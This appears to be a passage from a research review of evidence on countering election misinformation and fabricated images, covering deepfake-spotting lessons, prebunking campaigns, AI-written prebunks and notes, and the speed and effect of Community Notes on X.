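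Geissler and colleagues attribute some of the earlier harm to the training materials. In a study of AI-made faces by Chen and colleagues, repeated lessons led people to call more faces synthetic, probably because the lessons contained no real ones. People who see only fakes in training may reasonably expect to meet more of them. In Geissler and colleagues' experiments, feedback was the only lesson that included real pictures, and the only one after which people rejected slightly fewer real pictures in both studies. It did not help them catch fakes, so the obvious next step is to combine the visual examples with real photographs.

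Lewis and colleagues cite research in which specific warnings reduced trust in true items less than general ones did. An election office that says "forgers may circulate fake arrest photographs this weekend" gives voters less reason to doubt a real debate clip than one that says "you can't believe what you see".

Fading is harder to solve. Inoculation lasts longer with reminders, so a lesson given in September may need repeating in October. Visual tips also go out of date. Geissler and colleagues made most of their teaching examples with DALL-E 3, and later generators make fewer of the errors those pictures show. A voter who has learned to look for extra fingers may wrongly take a normal hand as proof that a picture is real. Hany Farid, a professor who develops deepfake detectors, said in Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that fakes now evade tools he built.

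Lessons in checking where a picture came from, for example with a reverse image search, should stay useful longer because they do not depend on visible flaws. Geissler and colleagues left these lessons out because the checks take time and people have to repeat them for every suspicious picture. Few people will do that in a feed of thousands, so most viewers have to rely on someone else's check.

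## Prebunking campaigns before elections

Few voters will spend several minutes on a lesson with practice pictures. Election offices and technology companies can reach more people by running short prebunking ads on social media, or by publishing answers to rumours that return at every election.

### A 19-second advertisement on Instagram

In February 2025, researchers at Cambridge University and Reality Team, an American non-profit, advertised a 19-second prebunking video to 375,597 Instagram users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. The video warned that people online use emotion to manipulate others, and gave the example of an invented headline linking yoga to cancer. One to ten days later, the researchers showed viewers another invented headline and asked whether it used fearmongering or a false dilemma. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy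 and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the 403 viewers who responded, 59.6 per cent correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2 per cent of 403 people in a control group. With the margin of error, the 21-point gap could be anywhere from about 15 to 28 points.

The gap probably overstates how much people learned from the video. The researchers reserved users born in April, July and October for the control group. Birth month should have nothing to do with skill at spotting manipulation, so polling everyone who was shown the video would have come close to a randomised experiment. But the researchers polled only the 45,285 people who had watched at least half of it, 12 per cent of those shown it. People who watch ten seconds of an advertisement about manipulation may already know more about the subject than people who swipe past, and the control group included both. Fewer than 1 per cent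 of the people polled in either group answered, and watchers answered at more than twice the rate of the control group.

A second poll five months later found almost the same gap, 66.4 per cent against 44.0, probably among different people. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a message about a single technique is easy to remember, though they also say that more motivated users may have answered the second time. Skills usually fade, but differences between kinds of people persist, so self-selection would produce a gap that had not shrunk after five months. Self-selection may also explain why watchers clicked a "learn more" link about three times as often as the control group, since people who watch advertisements probably also click on them more.

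The poll also had only one headline, with two possible answers and no neutral headline for comparison, so people who had become more likely to call any headline fearmongering would have seemed better at spotting it. The control group did worse than chance, which suggests that many people found the question confusing. A video about frightening headlines may have helped mainly by pointing to the right answer.

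A randomised campaign on YouTube gives a better idea of the likely effect. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made humorous, non-political videos about five manipulation techniques, including emotional language and personal attacks. According to van der Linden and colleagues, people who had seen the videos as YouTube advertisements in the previous 24 hours were about 5 to 10 per cent better than a control group at naming the technique.

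Even if the Instagram video caused the whole 21-point gap, the average gain among everyone shown it would be only about 2.6 points, because so few of them watched it. The campaign would still be cheap. At the reported price of $8.25 per thousand showings, its 889,336 showings cost about $7,300, or 76 cents for each extra person who could name the technique. If the true gain among watchers was five points, the cost per extra person rises to a little over $3.

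### Videos for the 2024 European elections

Google, its Jigsaw unit and Moonshot, a non-profit that works on online harms, ran the largest prebunking campaign so far before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Three animated videos explained scapegoating, the removal of context, and personal attacks meant to discredit opponents. They reached more than 120 million YouTube users. Google's own YouTube surveys found an average improvement of 1.53 per cent, the same order of magnitude as the 2.6 points calculated above for Instagram.

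Three months after the vote, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026, *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*) tested the videos in 13 surveys totaling 19,735 people. All were aged 45 or over, a group that votes more and shared more misinformation in earlier research. Each person watched one of the 50-second videos or a clip of Lionel Messi's football highlights, then judged a mixture of manipulative and neutral statements and headlines. One manipulative item blamed the failure of local businesses on teenagers' online shopping addiction, while its neutral counterpart gave the share of Americans with a shopping addiction. The effects below are differences from the football-clip group, in standard deviations.

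| Outcome | Scapegoating video | Missing-context video | Discrediting video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating manipulative items as manipulative | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Rating neutral items as manipulative | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Naming the technique in manipulative items | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Seeing that neutral items use no technique | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.13 |
| Willingness to share manipulative items | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
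| Willingness to share neutral items | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The ratings in the first two rows are the most encouraging result. Viewers rated manipulative items slightly more manipulative and did not become more suspicious of neutral ones, which widened the gap between the two by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points on the seven-point scale.

The larger effects on naming techniques are less impressive than they look, because viewers also began to see techniques that weren't there. By a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, the scapegoating video led people to identify scapegoating about 14 percentage points more often, but also to see some technique in neutral items about 8 points more often. Biddlestone and colleagues combine these results into a "technique discernment" score, which the videos raised by 0.20 to 0.38. By their description, the score is the share of manipulative items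 that people got right minus the share of neutral items that they got right. A person who saw scapegoating in everything would get the highest possible score, so the increase in false accusations counts as an improvement. They suspect that people made these errors because the unfamiliar wrong answers on the list confused them, but the control group chose from the same kind of list.

The videos did little to reduce sharing of manipulative posts. Sharing decisions improved almost entirely because people became more willing to share neutral items, and the scapegoating video made them slightly more willing to share scapegoating posts too.

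In France, Germany and Italy, the researchers also tried 20-second versions. These helped people name techniques, but only the version on discrediting changed people's judgments of how manipulative the items were.

Most effects did not depend on age within this older sample, whose average age was 57. The two exceptions involved the videos about discrediting. The short one improved ratings only among younger participants, and the long one raised confidence in spotting such attacks only among participants of average age or older. Earlier laboratory tests with Americans had found much larger effects on naming techniques, of about 0.50. But nobody under 45 took part in the European surveys, so age can't be separated from other differences between the studies, such as language and the videos themselves. Some effects also depended on education. For instance, the scapegoating video did not help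 people with little formal education name the technique.

The results also varied by country. The missing-context video raised technique scores by 0.28 standard deviations in Spain but lowered them by 0.16 in Flemish-speaking Belgium. People who remembered seeing one of the videos before the surveys were more confident but worse at detecting manipulation than people who did not. The two groups may have differed to begin with, but this result does not suggest that the campaign was still working three months later.

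### Answering a known rumour in advance

An election office can be fairly sure that someone will allege stolen ballots, so it can rebut the claim in advance. In *Prebunking and Credible Source Corrections Increase Election Credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues tested such prebunks in the United States and Brazil, where Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro had falsely blamed fraud for their defeats.

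In the weeks before the 2022 midterms, 3,772 Americans read one of three sets of short articles. The prebunk, which used material from the federal cybersecurity agency, warned that people might hear false rumours about the coming election and explained how officials protect postal ballots, drop boxes, voting machines and voter rolls. A "credible sources" correction quoted Republican judges, governors and officials who had accepted Joe Biden's victory in 2020. The control group read about subjects such as hiking.

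Both messages at first raised the share of respondents who said Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner. It was 71.8 per cent in the control group, 75.4 after the prebunk and 76.1 after the Republican endorsements. Among Republicans, the endorsements raised the share from 32.5 to 43.8 per cent, while the prebunk raised it to 38.5.

The researchers surveyed the same people again in December and January. The effects of the endorsements were mostly too small to detect, but the prebunk had a significant effect on four of five outcomes in at least one of these surveys. This is the main evidence that prebunking lasts longer, and it is uneven. Two of the four effects, both on how many seats in Congress people thought fraud had decided, were not significant immediately after the prebunk. Another, on confidence in the 2022 count, was significant in January but not in December. Chance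 probably explains some of this pattern, so the prebunk's advantage over the endorsements is less certain than the number of significant results suggests.

The Brazilian experiment, with 2,949 people in February 2023, compared the two messages more clearly but had no follow-up. Both raised confidence in the 2022 election by about the same amount, from 56.6 per cent to 63.4 after the prebunk and 64.2 after statements by Bolsonaro's allies and neutral observers. But the prebunk did significantly better on seven of nine outcomes. Among Bolsonaro's warmest supporters, 54.1 per cent of the control group believed false claims about how the election worked, compared with 39.7 per cent after the prebunk and 55.0 per cent after the statements by allies and observers.

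In a further American experiment in January 2023, 2,030 people from the earlier panel read a new prebunk with or without a forewarning that politically motivated groups were using misleading tactics. The version without the warning significantly improved five of six measures of election confidence and fraud beliefs, while the version with it significantly improved none, although inoculation theory treats the warning as essential. The direct difference between the versions was significant for only one of the six measures, so the experiment does not establish that the warning makes a prebunk ineffective. Both versions also reduced belief in false statements, from 19.5 per cent to 12.3 with the warning and 10.6 without it. Among Republicans, it fell from 41.3 per cent to 24.4 and 19.7 respectively.

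Carey and colleagues conclude that the facts about election security produced the prebunk's effect. The warning may have put some Republicans off because it sounded like an accusation against their side. On this evidence, an election office can leave out the warning and just explain how it checks ballots, with little loss of effect.

Participants had to stay on each article for at least ten seconds and answer a question about it. If they answered incorrectly, they had to reread the article, up to twice. On Instagram, where people were free to scroll past, only 12 per cent watched ten seconds of video. The experiments show how much the information can help people who read it, which is more than a published web page would help the average voter.

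### Prebunks written by AI

Writing a separate prebunk for each rumour takes time that election offices may not have late in a campaign. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the prebunks. Experts had refined the prompt in earlier work by reviewing the drafts it produced. About nine in ten participants discussed the material with a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and the rest read it as an article.

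The 5,432 registered American voters took part between 24 October and 4 November 2024, in the last days of the presidential campaign. Some received a prebunk about non-citizens voting or about errors in the voter rolls, such as dead people still being registered. Others received neutral AI-written material on subjects such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted the rumours. This test was stricter than those above because people saw the full falsehood after the prebunk.

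The prebunk lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with the neutral material. Belief rose by about 0.19 points in the control group after the articles and fell by about 0.13 in the prebunked group. The difference was 0.20 points and still significant when 4,385 of the participants answered again between 11 and 15 November, after the election.

The prebunk also lowered belief in the rumours it had not covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 after the election. These drops were larger than those for the rumours it did cover, but participants had just read articles promoting the covered rumours. People probably drew a general lesson about election security from the explanation of one safeguard.

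Confidence that the country's votes would be counted properly rose by 0.16 points, but after the election the gain was half as large and no longer statistically significant. By then, Trump's victory had raised Republicans' confidence by about a point, which would have hidden most of an effect that size.

These changes are small, but they are averages over everyone assigned a prebunk, including the three in ten chatbot users who sent fewer than three messages. Among people who engaged with the material, the initial effect on belief in rumours was 0.46 points, though these people may differ from those who did not engage. The chatbot was not noticeably better than the article at reducing belief in rumours. Only 624 people read articles, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but an office with a small budget has little reason to build a chatbot for this purpose.

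### How quickly the effect fades

The effects of prebunks seem to last somewhat longer than those of the British fact check of 2017, though they also fade. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tracked the effects of three kinds of prebunk for about a month, in five experiments with 11,759 people in total. The prebunks were a text explaining the scientific consensus on climate change, a game in which players spread invented misinformation in a mock social network, and a video about emotional language, the same technique the Instagram advertisement covered. Some participants also received a booster, a second message after about nine days.

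| Prebunk | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not reported here | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Effects are in standard deviations, but the rows are not directly comparable because each format had its own outcome measure. The text prebunk lost about half its effect in the first eight days and then faded more slowly, as memories usually do. How much people remembered of a prebunk predicted its effect better than how motivated they felt to resist misinformation.

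The video's effect lasted a month, but participants had answered test questions straight after watching, which Maertens and colleagues count as a kind of booster. They also write that the effect lost statistical significance within two weeks without such a quiz. A voter who sees an advertisement and takes no quiz will probably forget it sooner than the table suggests.

The effect of a booster video depended on its content. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 for people who saw a second video repeating how to spot emotional manipulation, compared with 0.23 for people who saw no second video. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A video that only reminded people of the threat left an effect of 0.26, barely more than with no booster, and did not make people feel more motivated. Showing the original video again left 0.25. A second reading of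 the text appeared to help (0.48 against 0.28), but this difference could be due to chance.

The threat booster's weak effect fits Carey and colleagues' finding about forewarnings. In both cases, people benefited from useful information but little or not at all from warnings. This suggests that a campaign could run its first prebunk about a month before the vote, then a shorter reminder of the prebunk's content, rather than of the danger, about nine or ten days later. Both would have to come sooner where many people vote early.

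### People and simulated people

The broadest prebunk teaches the whole range of persuasive tricks, so that people can judge new claims that no one has checked yet. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) compiles such a list from 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined in 51 languages. Its briefing describes 13 groups of strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, explains how people combine them, and notes that using such a strategy does not make a claim false.

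Researchers tested the briefing on 749 American adults and on GPT-4o-mini, a language model that answered as 50 simulated American adults with profiles built from real survey answers. The real and simulated adults used a seven-point scale to rate how believable they found true claims and false ones written by AI.

| Raters | Gap between true and false claims | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated adults | Widened by 1.29 points | Yes |
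| Real adults, all claims | Widened by 0.23 points | No |
| Real adults, unfamiliar claims | Widened by 0.42 points | Yes |
| Real adults, familiar claims | Widened by 0.04 points | No |

The simulated adults gained more than five times as much as the real ones, so this kind of simulation is a poor guide to how a prebunk will affect voters. With about 150 people in each of five groups, the human experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an average effect as small as the one it found. The gain on unfamiliar claims matters more for elections, because a fake that appears in the last days of a campaign is new to everyone. The researchers planned that comparison in advance, but it was a secondary test, and its uncertainty range runs from almost nothing to 0.80 points.

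The briefing did not make people doubt true claims, which they rated at about 5.1 whether or not they had read it. Earlier results on this point conflict. The paper cites a reanalysis of prebunking games, which found that they made people more sceptical without improving their judgement, and an experiment in which training on emotional language helped people tell true from false only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy.

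### From written claims to fabricated pictures

Participants in these studies never had to judge a fabricated picture. Even the European test of the missing-context video, which came closest to the problem of cheapfakes, used words instead of images. In one item, participants read that they were looking at a peaceful photo under a headline about a violent protest. Linegar and colleagues note that their prebunks were text only and call for audio and video versions. The deepfake lessons in the previous section used realistic fakes, but participants took them as part of a study rather than during a campaign.

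Lessons about manipulative rhetoric may not help viewers recognize fakes that don't use it. The fake bulletin announcing Catherine Connolly's withdrawal calmly imitated an ordinary news report, so a viewer who had learned to spot fearmongering, scapegoating and personal attacks would have found none. The caption on the picture of the blue-haired voter in California was closer to what the videos describe, but a forger can easily leave such a caption out.

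Prebunks about how elections work look more promising against some fakes. The American and Brazilian experiments suggest that people remember and use concrete information about procedures. Before the last week of a campaign, an electoral commission could explain how it would announce a candidate's withdrawal or a cancelled vote, and where voters could check. Voters who knew this would have a reason to doubt the Connolly video, however realistic it looked. The same approach could help with pictures of ballot stuffing, but not with a fake arrest or confession, since no election procedure contradicts them.

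Nor did any of these campaigns measure what people thought of a politician afterwards, which can suffer even among viewers who doubt the footage.

A field test would have to be very large. Suppose 40 per cent of people believe a fake, about as many as believed the invented Warren scandal, and an advertisement lowers this by ten points among the 12 per cent who watch it. Belief would then fall by an average of 1.2 points among everyone shown the advertisement. Researchers would need about 26,000 answers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop, and at the Instagram poll's response rates they would have to invite several million people. It would be cheaper to repeat the 2024 experiment with American voters and add a mix of fabricated and real pictures to the follow-up survey. The researchers would then have to tell participants, before they voted, which pictures were fake.

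## How fast Community Notes arrive on X and what they prevent

Community Notes are corrections that X users write under one another's posts. They respond to a particular post after it appears, whereas prebunking campaigns have to guess what forgers will post. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code that scores them, so researchers can compare how fast a post spread before and after its note appeared. In the main studies, a note cuts later reposts by about half or more. But X never shows most notes publicly, and the rest usually appear after most of the reposting is over.

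### From a draft note to a public one

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) describes how Community Notes works. Contributors need six months on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. At first they can only rate other people's notes, and they can write their own once their ratings have matched the final verdicts often enough. A writer picks a post, marks it as misleading or not, and explains why, usually with a link to a source.

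At this stage only other contributors can see the note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X does not consider displaying it until it has at least five ratings. In the pilot version, X displayed whichever note had the most helpful ratings, and contributors tended to approve notes from their own political side. X then adopted a "bridging" algorithm, which treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

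predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates contributors' viewpoints from their past ratings, not from any record of their politics, so two people who regularly disagree end up at opposite ends of the scale. If only people at one end like a note, the formula attributes their ratings to viewpoint, and the note's helpfulness estimate stays low. If people at both ends like it, viewpoint can't explain the ratings and the estimate rises. At about 0.40, X shows the note to everyone, directly under the post. Later ratings can still remove the note until two weeks after its submission, when X locks its status.

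Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* that X automatically adds a post's note to other posts with the same image or link. This matters for fabricated pictures because people post the same fake many times. A copy uploaded after the note is approved can carry the correction almost from the start, although X may fail to match a cropped or edited copy.

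### Why agreement takes time

Much of the delay comes before anyone writes the note. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) timed notes from January 2023 to May 2025 in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*. On average, a post's first helpful note appeared after 65.7 hours, and helpful notes were approved 21.7 hours after they were written. If both averages cover the same notes, about 44 hours, or two thirds of the delay, passed before the note was written. Most of Lead Stories' delay on the Epstein picture also came before it began checking.

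Notes written late also took longer to be approved and were approved less often. Fewer people probably see an old post, so its note collects ratings slowly.

Even a note written promptly needs approval from people who usually disagree before it appears, and contributors tend to mark down notes by their political opponents. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a test of the algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets, in which a small share of biased raters could keep helpful notes hidden. The post that attracted the most notes in the system's first four years was Donald Trump's police mugshot, captioned "Election Interference, Never Surrender!" It drew 90 notes, and none had been approved when Mohammadi and colleagues checked. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*, also discuss why this kind of fact-checking struggles with polarising topics.

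Organised groups can exploit the requirement. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on a post by the account Shadow of Ezra, which contributors rated helpful about three hours after it was proposed. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. The Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia Journalism School, found at least twenty similar appeals by this account and one other.

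Users notice a falsehood far sooner than they agree on a note about it. In a study of 2.2 million posts, cited by Mohammadi and colleagues, 99.3 per cent of misleading posts received a reply debunking them within two hours, while notes took an average of 24 hours to appear. Replies don't need approval, but many people who see a post never open the replies.

### Eighteen minutes, fifteen hours or fourteen days

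Published delays for Community Notes range from minutes to weeks because they measure different things. At the fast end, Engadget's *X is trying to make Community Notes faster with ‘lightning notes’* reports X's own best case after the company rebuilt its scoring system. At the slow end, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found an average of 14 days in its analysis of 1.76 million notes. *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) reports a delay between the two.

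| Reported delay | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes 20 seconds, at best | The post appears | The note appears | Engadget, from X |
| Median 6.2 hours, average 21.7 | Somebody writes the note | It earns a helpful rating | Razuvayevskaya and colleagues |
| Average 26 hours | Somebody writes the note | It earns a helpful rating | Mohammadi and colleagues |
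| Median 14.3 hours, average 15.5 | The post appears | The note appears | Renault and colleagues |
| Median 15.3 hours, average 65.7 | The post appears | Its first helpful note appears | Razuvayevskaya and colleagues |
| Average 14 days | Somebody submits the note | X publishes it "in a definite way" | DDIA |

The two medians of about 15 hours are the best guide to how long a typical displayed note takes to appear, because some notes arrive days late and pull the average far above the median. Renault and colleagues' average is close to their median, probably because they followed posts for only 36 hours.

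The 14-day figure most likely measures how long a note takes to reach its locked status, since X locks a note after exactly two weeks. If so, a note that appeared after six hours and stayed up would still count as taking 14 days. DDIA's figure for 2022, more than 100 days, supports this reading. X introduced the lock in January 2023 and immediately applied it to all older notes, so a note from summer 2022 would have counted as taking about half a year.

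The best case is a single note that X says went live 14 minutes and 33 seconds after somebody wrote it. Nobody has published how often notes appear that quickly. The research data end in mid-2025, and X has since changed the system. According to a public comment submitted to and published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X began testing a new scoring method in November 2025 after criticism that the system was slow. AI programs now write about half of the notes, according to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. Typical delays may therefore now be shorter than 15 hours.

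### Notes that never appear

About nine in ten notes never reach the public. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 8.3 per cent of the notes from the first four years earned helpful status, while 87.7 per cent were still waiting for enough agreement. Only 13.55 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note displayed one. Renault and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of notes were displayed in an earlier period, and DDIA found that the rate for English notes fell from 9.5 per cent in 2023 to 4.9 per cent in early 2025. Contributors were writing notes faster than others could rate them, and by early 2025, 17 per cent of English notes had no ratings.

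Hiding a note does not always lose a correction, because some hidden notes are wrong, some duplicate a better note, and many argue that the post needs no note. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found notes of this last kind on about 68 per cent of the posts they studied.

Two studies of election falsehoods avoid this problem by starting from claims or notes that researchers had already checked. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that 74 per cent of accurate notes about the 2024 US election never appeared. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) describes a study by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published two weeks before the November midterms. Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1 per cent of the false election claims NewsGuard examined, including some that X's owner, Elon Musk,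 had promoted.

X sometimes stops displaying a note after it has appeared. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 437,396 notes written up to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, but later stopped displaying 13,202 of those, or 30.2 per cent. People who saw the posts after that saw no correction.

### What happens to a post after its note appears

Viral posts attract more notes and fact checks, so the three main studies build comparison groups, each with its own method.

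Renault and colleagues compared 575 posts whose notes scored just above the display threshold, between 0.40 and 0.43, with 711 posts whose notes scored just below it, between 0.37 and 0.40. Contributors found the two sets of notes almost equally helpful, but only the first set was visible to the public. The researchers then compared how reposting changed in each group over the same hours, a method called difference-in-differences. Visible notes reduced reposts by 49.1 per cent, replies by 32.4 per cent and quotes (reposts with an added comment) by 34.6 per cent. As a check, they paired 1,700 posts with others that had spread in the same way until the note appeared. After that point, the posts with notes averaged 594 reposts, against 1,250 expected without a note, a reduction of 52 per cent.

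In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) used a much larger dataset, with minute-by-minute repost counts for 237,677 English-language posts that had proposed notes and more than 431 million reposts in total. They matched each post that displayed a note with a similar post that did not, using features such as the author's followers and the post's topic. In the hours after the note appeared, reposts were 62.0 per cent lower than the comparison predicted. A University of Giessen source with the same title gives the figures from the later published version, 61.2 per cent across 237,180 posts.

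The cut in reposts was 38.6 per cent in the first hour after the note and 68.2 per cent by the twelfth. It probably grew partly because each repost a note prevents also prevents the later reposts it would have led to. This could also explain why X's own randomised test during the pilot found a smaller effect. Users shown notes in that test were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or share the post than users who were not. Such a test measures each person's reaction but misses most of the effect on people who would have seen later reposts.

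Chuai and colleagues' other results give mixed evidence on how well notes work against fabricated political pictures. Notes cut reposts by 64.4 per cent on posts with an image or video and by 53.9 per cent on posts without one. But the reduction was smaller for political posts (57.8 per cent) than for other posts (63.6 per cent), and smaller for verified accounts (58.9 per cent) than for unverified ones (73.8 per cent). Chuai and colleagues did not report a figure for political posts with pictures.

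Slaughter and colleagues (corrected March 2026) compared each post that received a note with a blend of other posts that had spread similarly before the note. Notes reduced reposts, likes, replies and views. Before the correction, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues summarised the fall in sharing as about half, with smaller falls in replies and views. Notes had a larger effect on altered images and videos than on other posts, which is encouraging for limiting deepfakes. Notes that took longer than about 47 hours to appear had almost no effect.

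All three studies are observational, so they may overstate the effect of notes. Contributors may agree on a note because a newspaper has just exposed the fake, which would have reduced reposts anyway. Renault and colleagues' comparison of posts just above and below the threshold guards against this best, because the same news should have affected both groups. That comparison also produced a lower estimate than their other one and Chuai and colleagues', so it is safer to assume that notes cut reposts by about half than by 62 per cent.

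Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. Renault and colleagues found that, near the threshold, authors had deleted 15.8 per cent of posts with visible notes and 8.6 per cent of posts without them. Chuai and colleagues found that a visible note roughly doubled the odds of deletion. The University of Rochester reports a smaller effect from another study, in which authors were 32 per cent more likely to delete a post with a public note.

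### How many reposts a note prevents

A note can only affect reposts that haven't happened yet. Let *r* be the share of later reposts that a note prevents, and *F*(*t*) the share of all reposts that a post would already have received by time *t*. If the note appears at time *t*, the share still to come is 1 − *F*(*t*), so

share of reposts prevented = *r* × (1 − *F*(*t*)).

Renault and colleagues measured *F* on posts whose notes never became public. These posts had received about half their reposts after 5 hours and 80 per cent after 16. At 15 hours, close to the median delay, *F* is therefore just under 80 per cent. With *r* at 49 per cent, a note published at 15 hours prevents 0.49 × 0.20, or about 10 per cent, of the reposts.

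Nobody has published *F*, the share of a post's reposts made by a given time, at 20 minutes, so it has to be estimated from a curve. If a post's rate of reposting halves every five hours, *F* is about 5 per cent at 20 minutes. But that curve fades too quickly, reaching 89 per cent at 16 hours when the published figure is 80. A curve that starts faster, has a longer tail and passes through both published points gives about 9 per cent at 20 minutes.

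| Note appears after | Reposts already made, *F* | Prevented if *r* = 49% | Prevented if *r* = 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 to 9% (estimated) | 45 to 47% | 56 to 59% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 25% | 31% |
| 15 hours | About 80% | 10% | 12% |

A note at 20 minutes would therefore prevent four to five times as many reposts as one at 15 hours. The larger *r* may be more accurate for early notes, because Chuai and colleagues found a cut of 68.0 per cent for notes that arrived within 4 to 8 hours and 46.1 per cent for those that took 20 to 24. They also simulated every note appearing two hours after the post, and estimated 53.1 per cent fewer reposts overall. The formula gives 53 per cent with their early-note figure of 68 per cent and their measured half-life of 5.75 hours. But the fastest note in their data took about an hour and a quarter, so any figure for 20 minutes is an extrapolation.

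In practice, notes have prevented more than 10 per cent of reposts. Renault and colleagues estimate an overall cut of 16.3 per cent, and Chuai and colleagues 15.3 per cent. The formula gives less at 15 hours because fast notes raise the average cut more than slow ones lower it. For example, one note at 2 hours and another at 28 have an average delay of 15 hours, but on the curve through the published points, with *r* at 49 per cent, they prevent about 34 and 4 per cent of reposts, an average of 19. Notes also reach highly visible posts sooner, according to Renault and colleagues. Chuai and colleagues' averages of 1,793 actual reposts and 2,239 expected ones fit this pattern, since they imply a 20 per cent cut in total reposts.

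These figures describe only posts that displayed a note. If 13.55 per cent of posts with proposed notes display one, and those posts lose 15.3 per cent of their reposts, the average cut across all posts with proposed notes is about 2 per cent. If all the displayed notes had appeared after 20 minutes, the cut would have been about 6 to 8 per cent. The true share of reposts prevented is probably somewhat higher, because posts that display notes tend to be more popular and some of the others were never misleading. Still, getting more of the accurate notes approved would help a campaign at least as much as speeding up the notes that already appear.

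When X attaches a note to every post with the same image, the note prevents a larger share of reposts than the formula suggests for a single post. Suppose a fake arrest photograph would collect 1,000 reposts, and its note appears after 15 hours and prevents about 100. The next morning another account uploads the same picture, which would also collect 1,000 reposts. If X attaches the note immediately, it prevents about 490 of them. Across both posts, the note prevents about 30 per cent of reposts, compared with 10 per cent for the original alone. A forger can avoid the note by changing the picture enough that X no longer matches it.

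### People who had already seen the post

Repost counts don't measure belief. Someone may not repost a fake arrest photograph because the note would embarrass them, yet still think that police probably arrested the candidate. Someone else may repost it because of the note, to mock whoever fell for it. Most people who see a post never repost it, so their reactions aren't in the data. Survey experiments ask about belief directly, but in the Dutch experiment a community note clearly lowered belief only for the immigration pictures.

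Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which anger in the replies rose by 13.2 per cent and moral outrage by 16.0 per cent after a note appeared, with stronger effects on political posts. People evidently notice notes, but the anger could come from readers who feel deceived or from supporters who resent the correction. Either way, it doesn't show whether people think less of the candidate in the picture.

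View counts are also a poor measure of whether a note failed, because anyone who sees the post after the note appears also sees the correction. A note can therefore improve what people believe without reducing views. But if views follow the same curve as reposts, only about a fifth of them come after a note that appears 15 hours after the post, and reducing reposts does not help people who saw the picture earlier.

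X could reach some of these people directly. Mehrotra (2026), in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted*, reported in July that X was working on a feature to notify people who had liked, replied to or reposted a post that later gets a note. Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, points out that X already appears to do this. A message could be worth sending even after 15 hours, when the note itself can prevent few reposts, because laboratory evidence suggests that a correction a day or two after exposure changes a viewer's mind about as well as an immediate one. It would still miss everyone who saw the picture without liking, replying to or reposting it.

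## AI-written fact checks and chatbots

Since September 2025, AI programs have done a growing share of the work of finding misleading posts on X and writing Community Notes about them. Notes have become more numerous and sometimes faster, but people still rate every one, which takes about as long for AI notes as for human-written ones. Chatbots such as X's Grok answer users without raters reviewing the answers first. The evidence for both AI notes and chatbots is better on written claims than on fabricated pictures.

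### How a program writes a note

X announced in July 2025 that it would let programs built by outside developers draft notes. Damian Collins, a former British technology minister, accused the company of "leaving it to bots to edit the news", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Experts warn X's AI fact checkers could fuel misinformation* (2025). X answered that people would still decide which notes appeared.

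In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) describe a program they ran from November 2025 to January 2026 to write notes on X posts. X sent the program posts that enough users had flagged as possibly misleading. The program collected each post's text, any post it quoted, and its images or video thumbnails. Grok then searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to look for sources from across the political spectrum. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the post needed a note. It rejected 29.0 per cent of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading and 6.9 per cent for lack of evidence, and drafted notes for the rest. Automatic checks removed drafts that were too long, had broken links or sounded opinionated. The program submitted the others to contributors, who could see that AI had written them.

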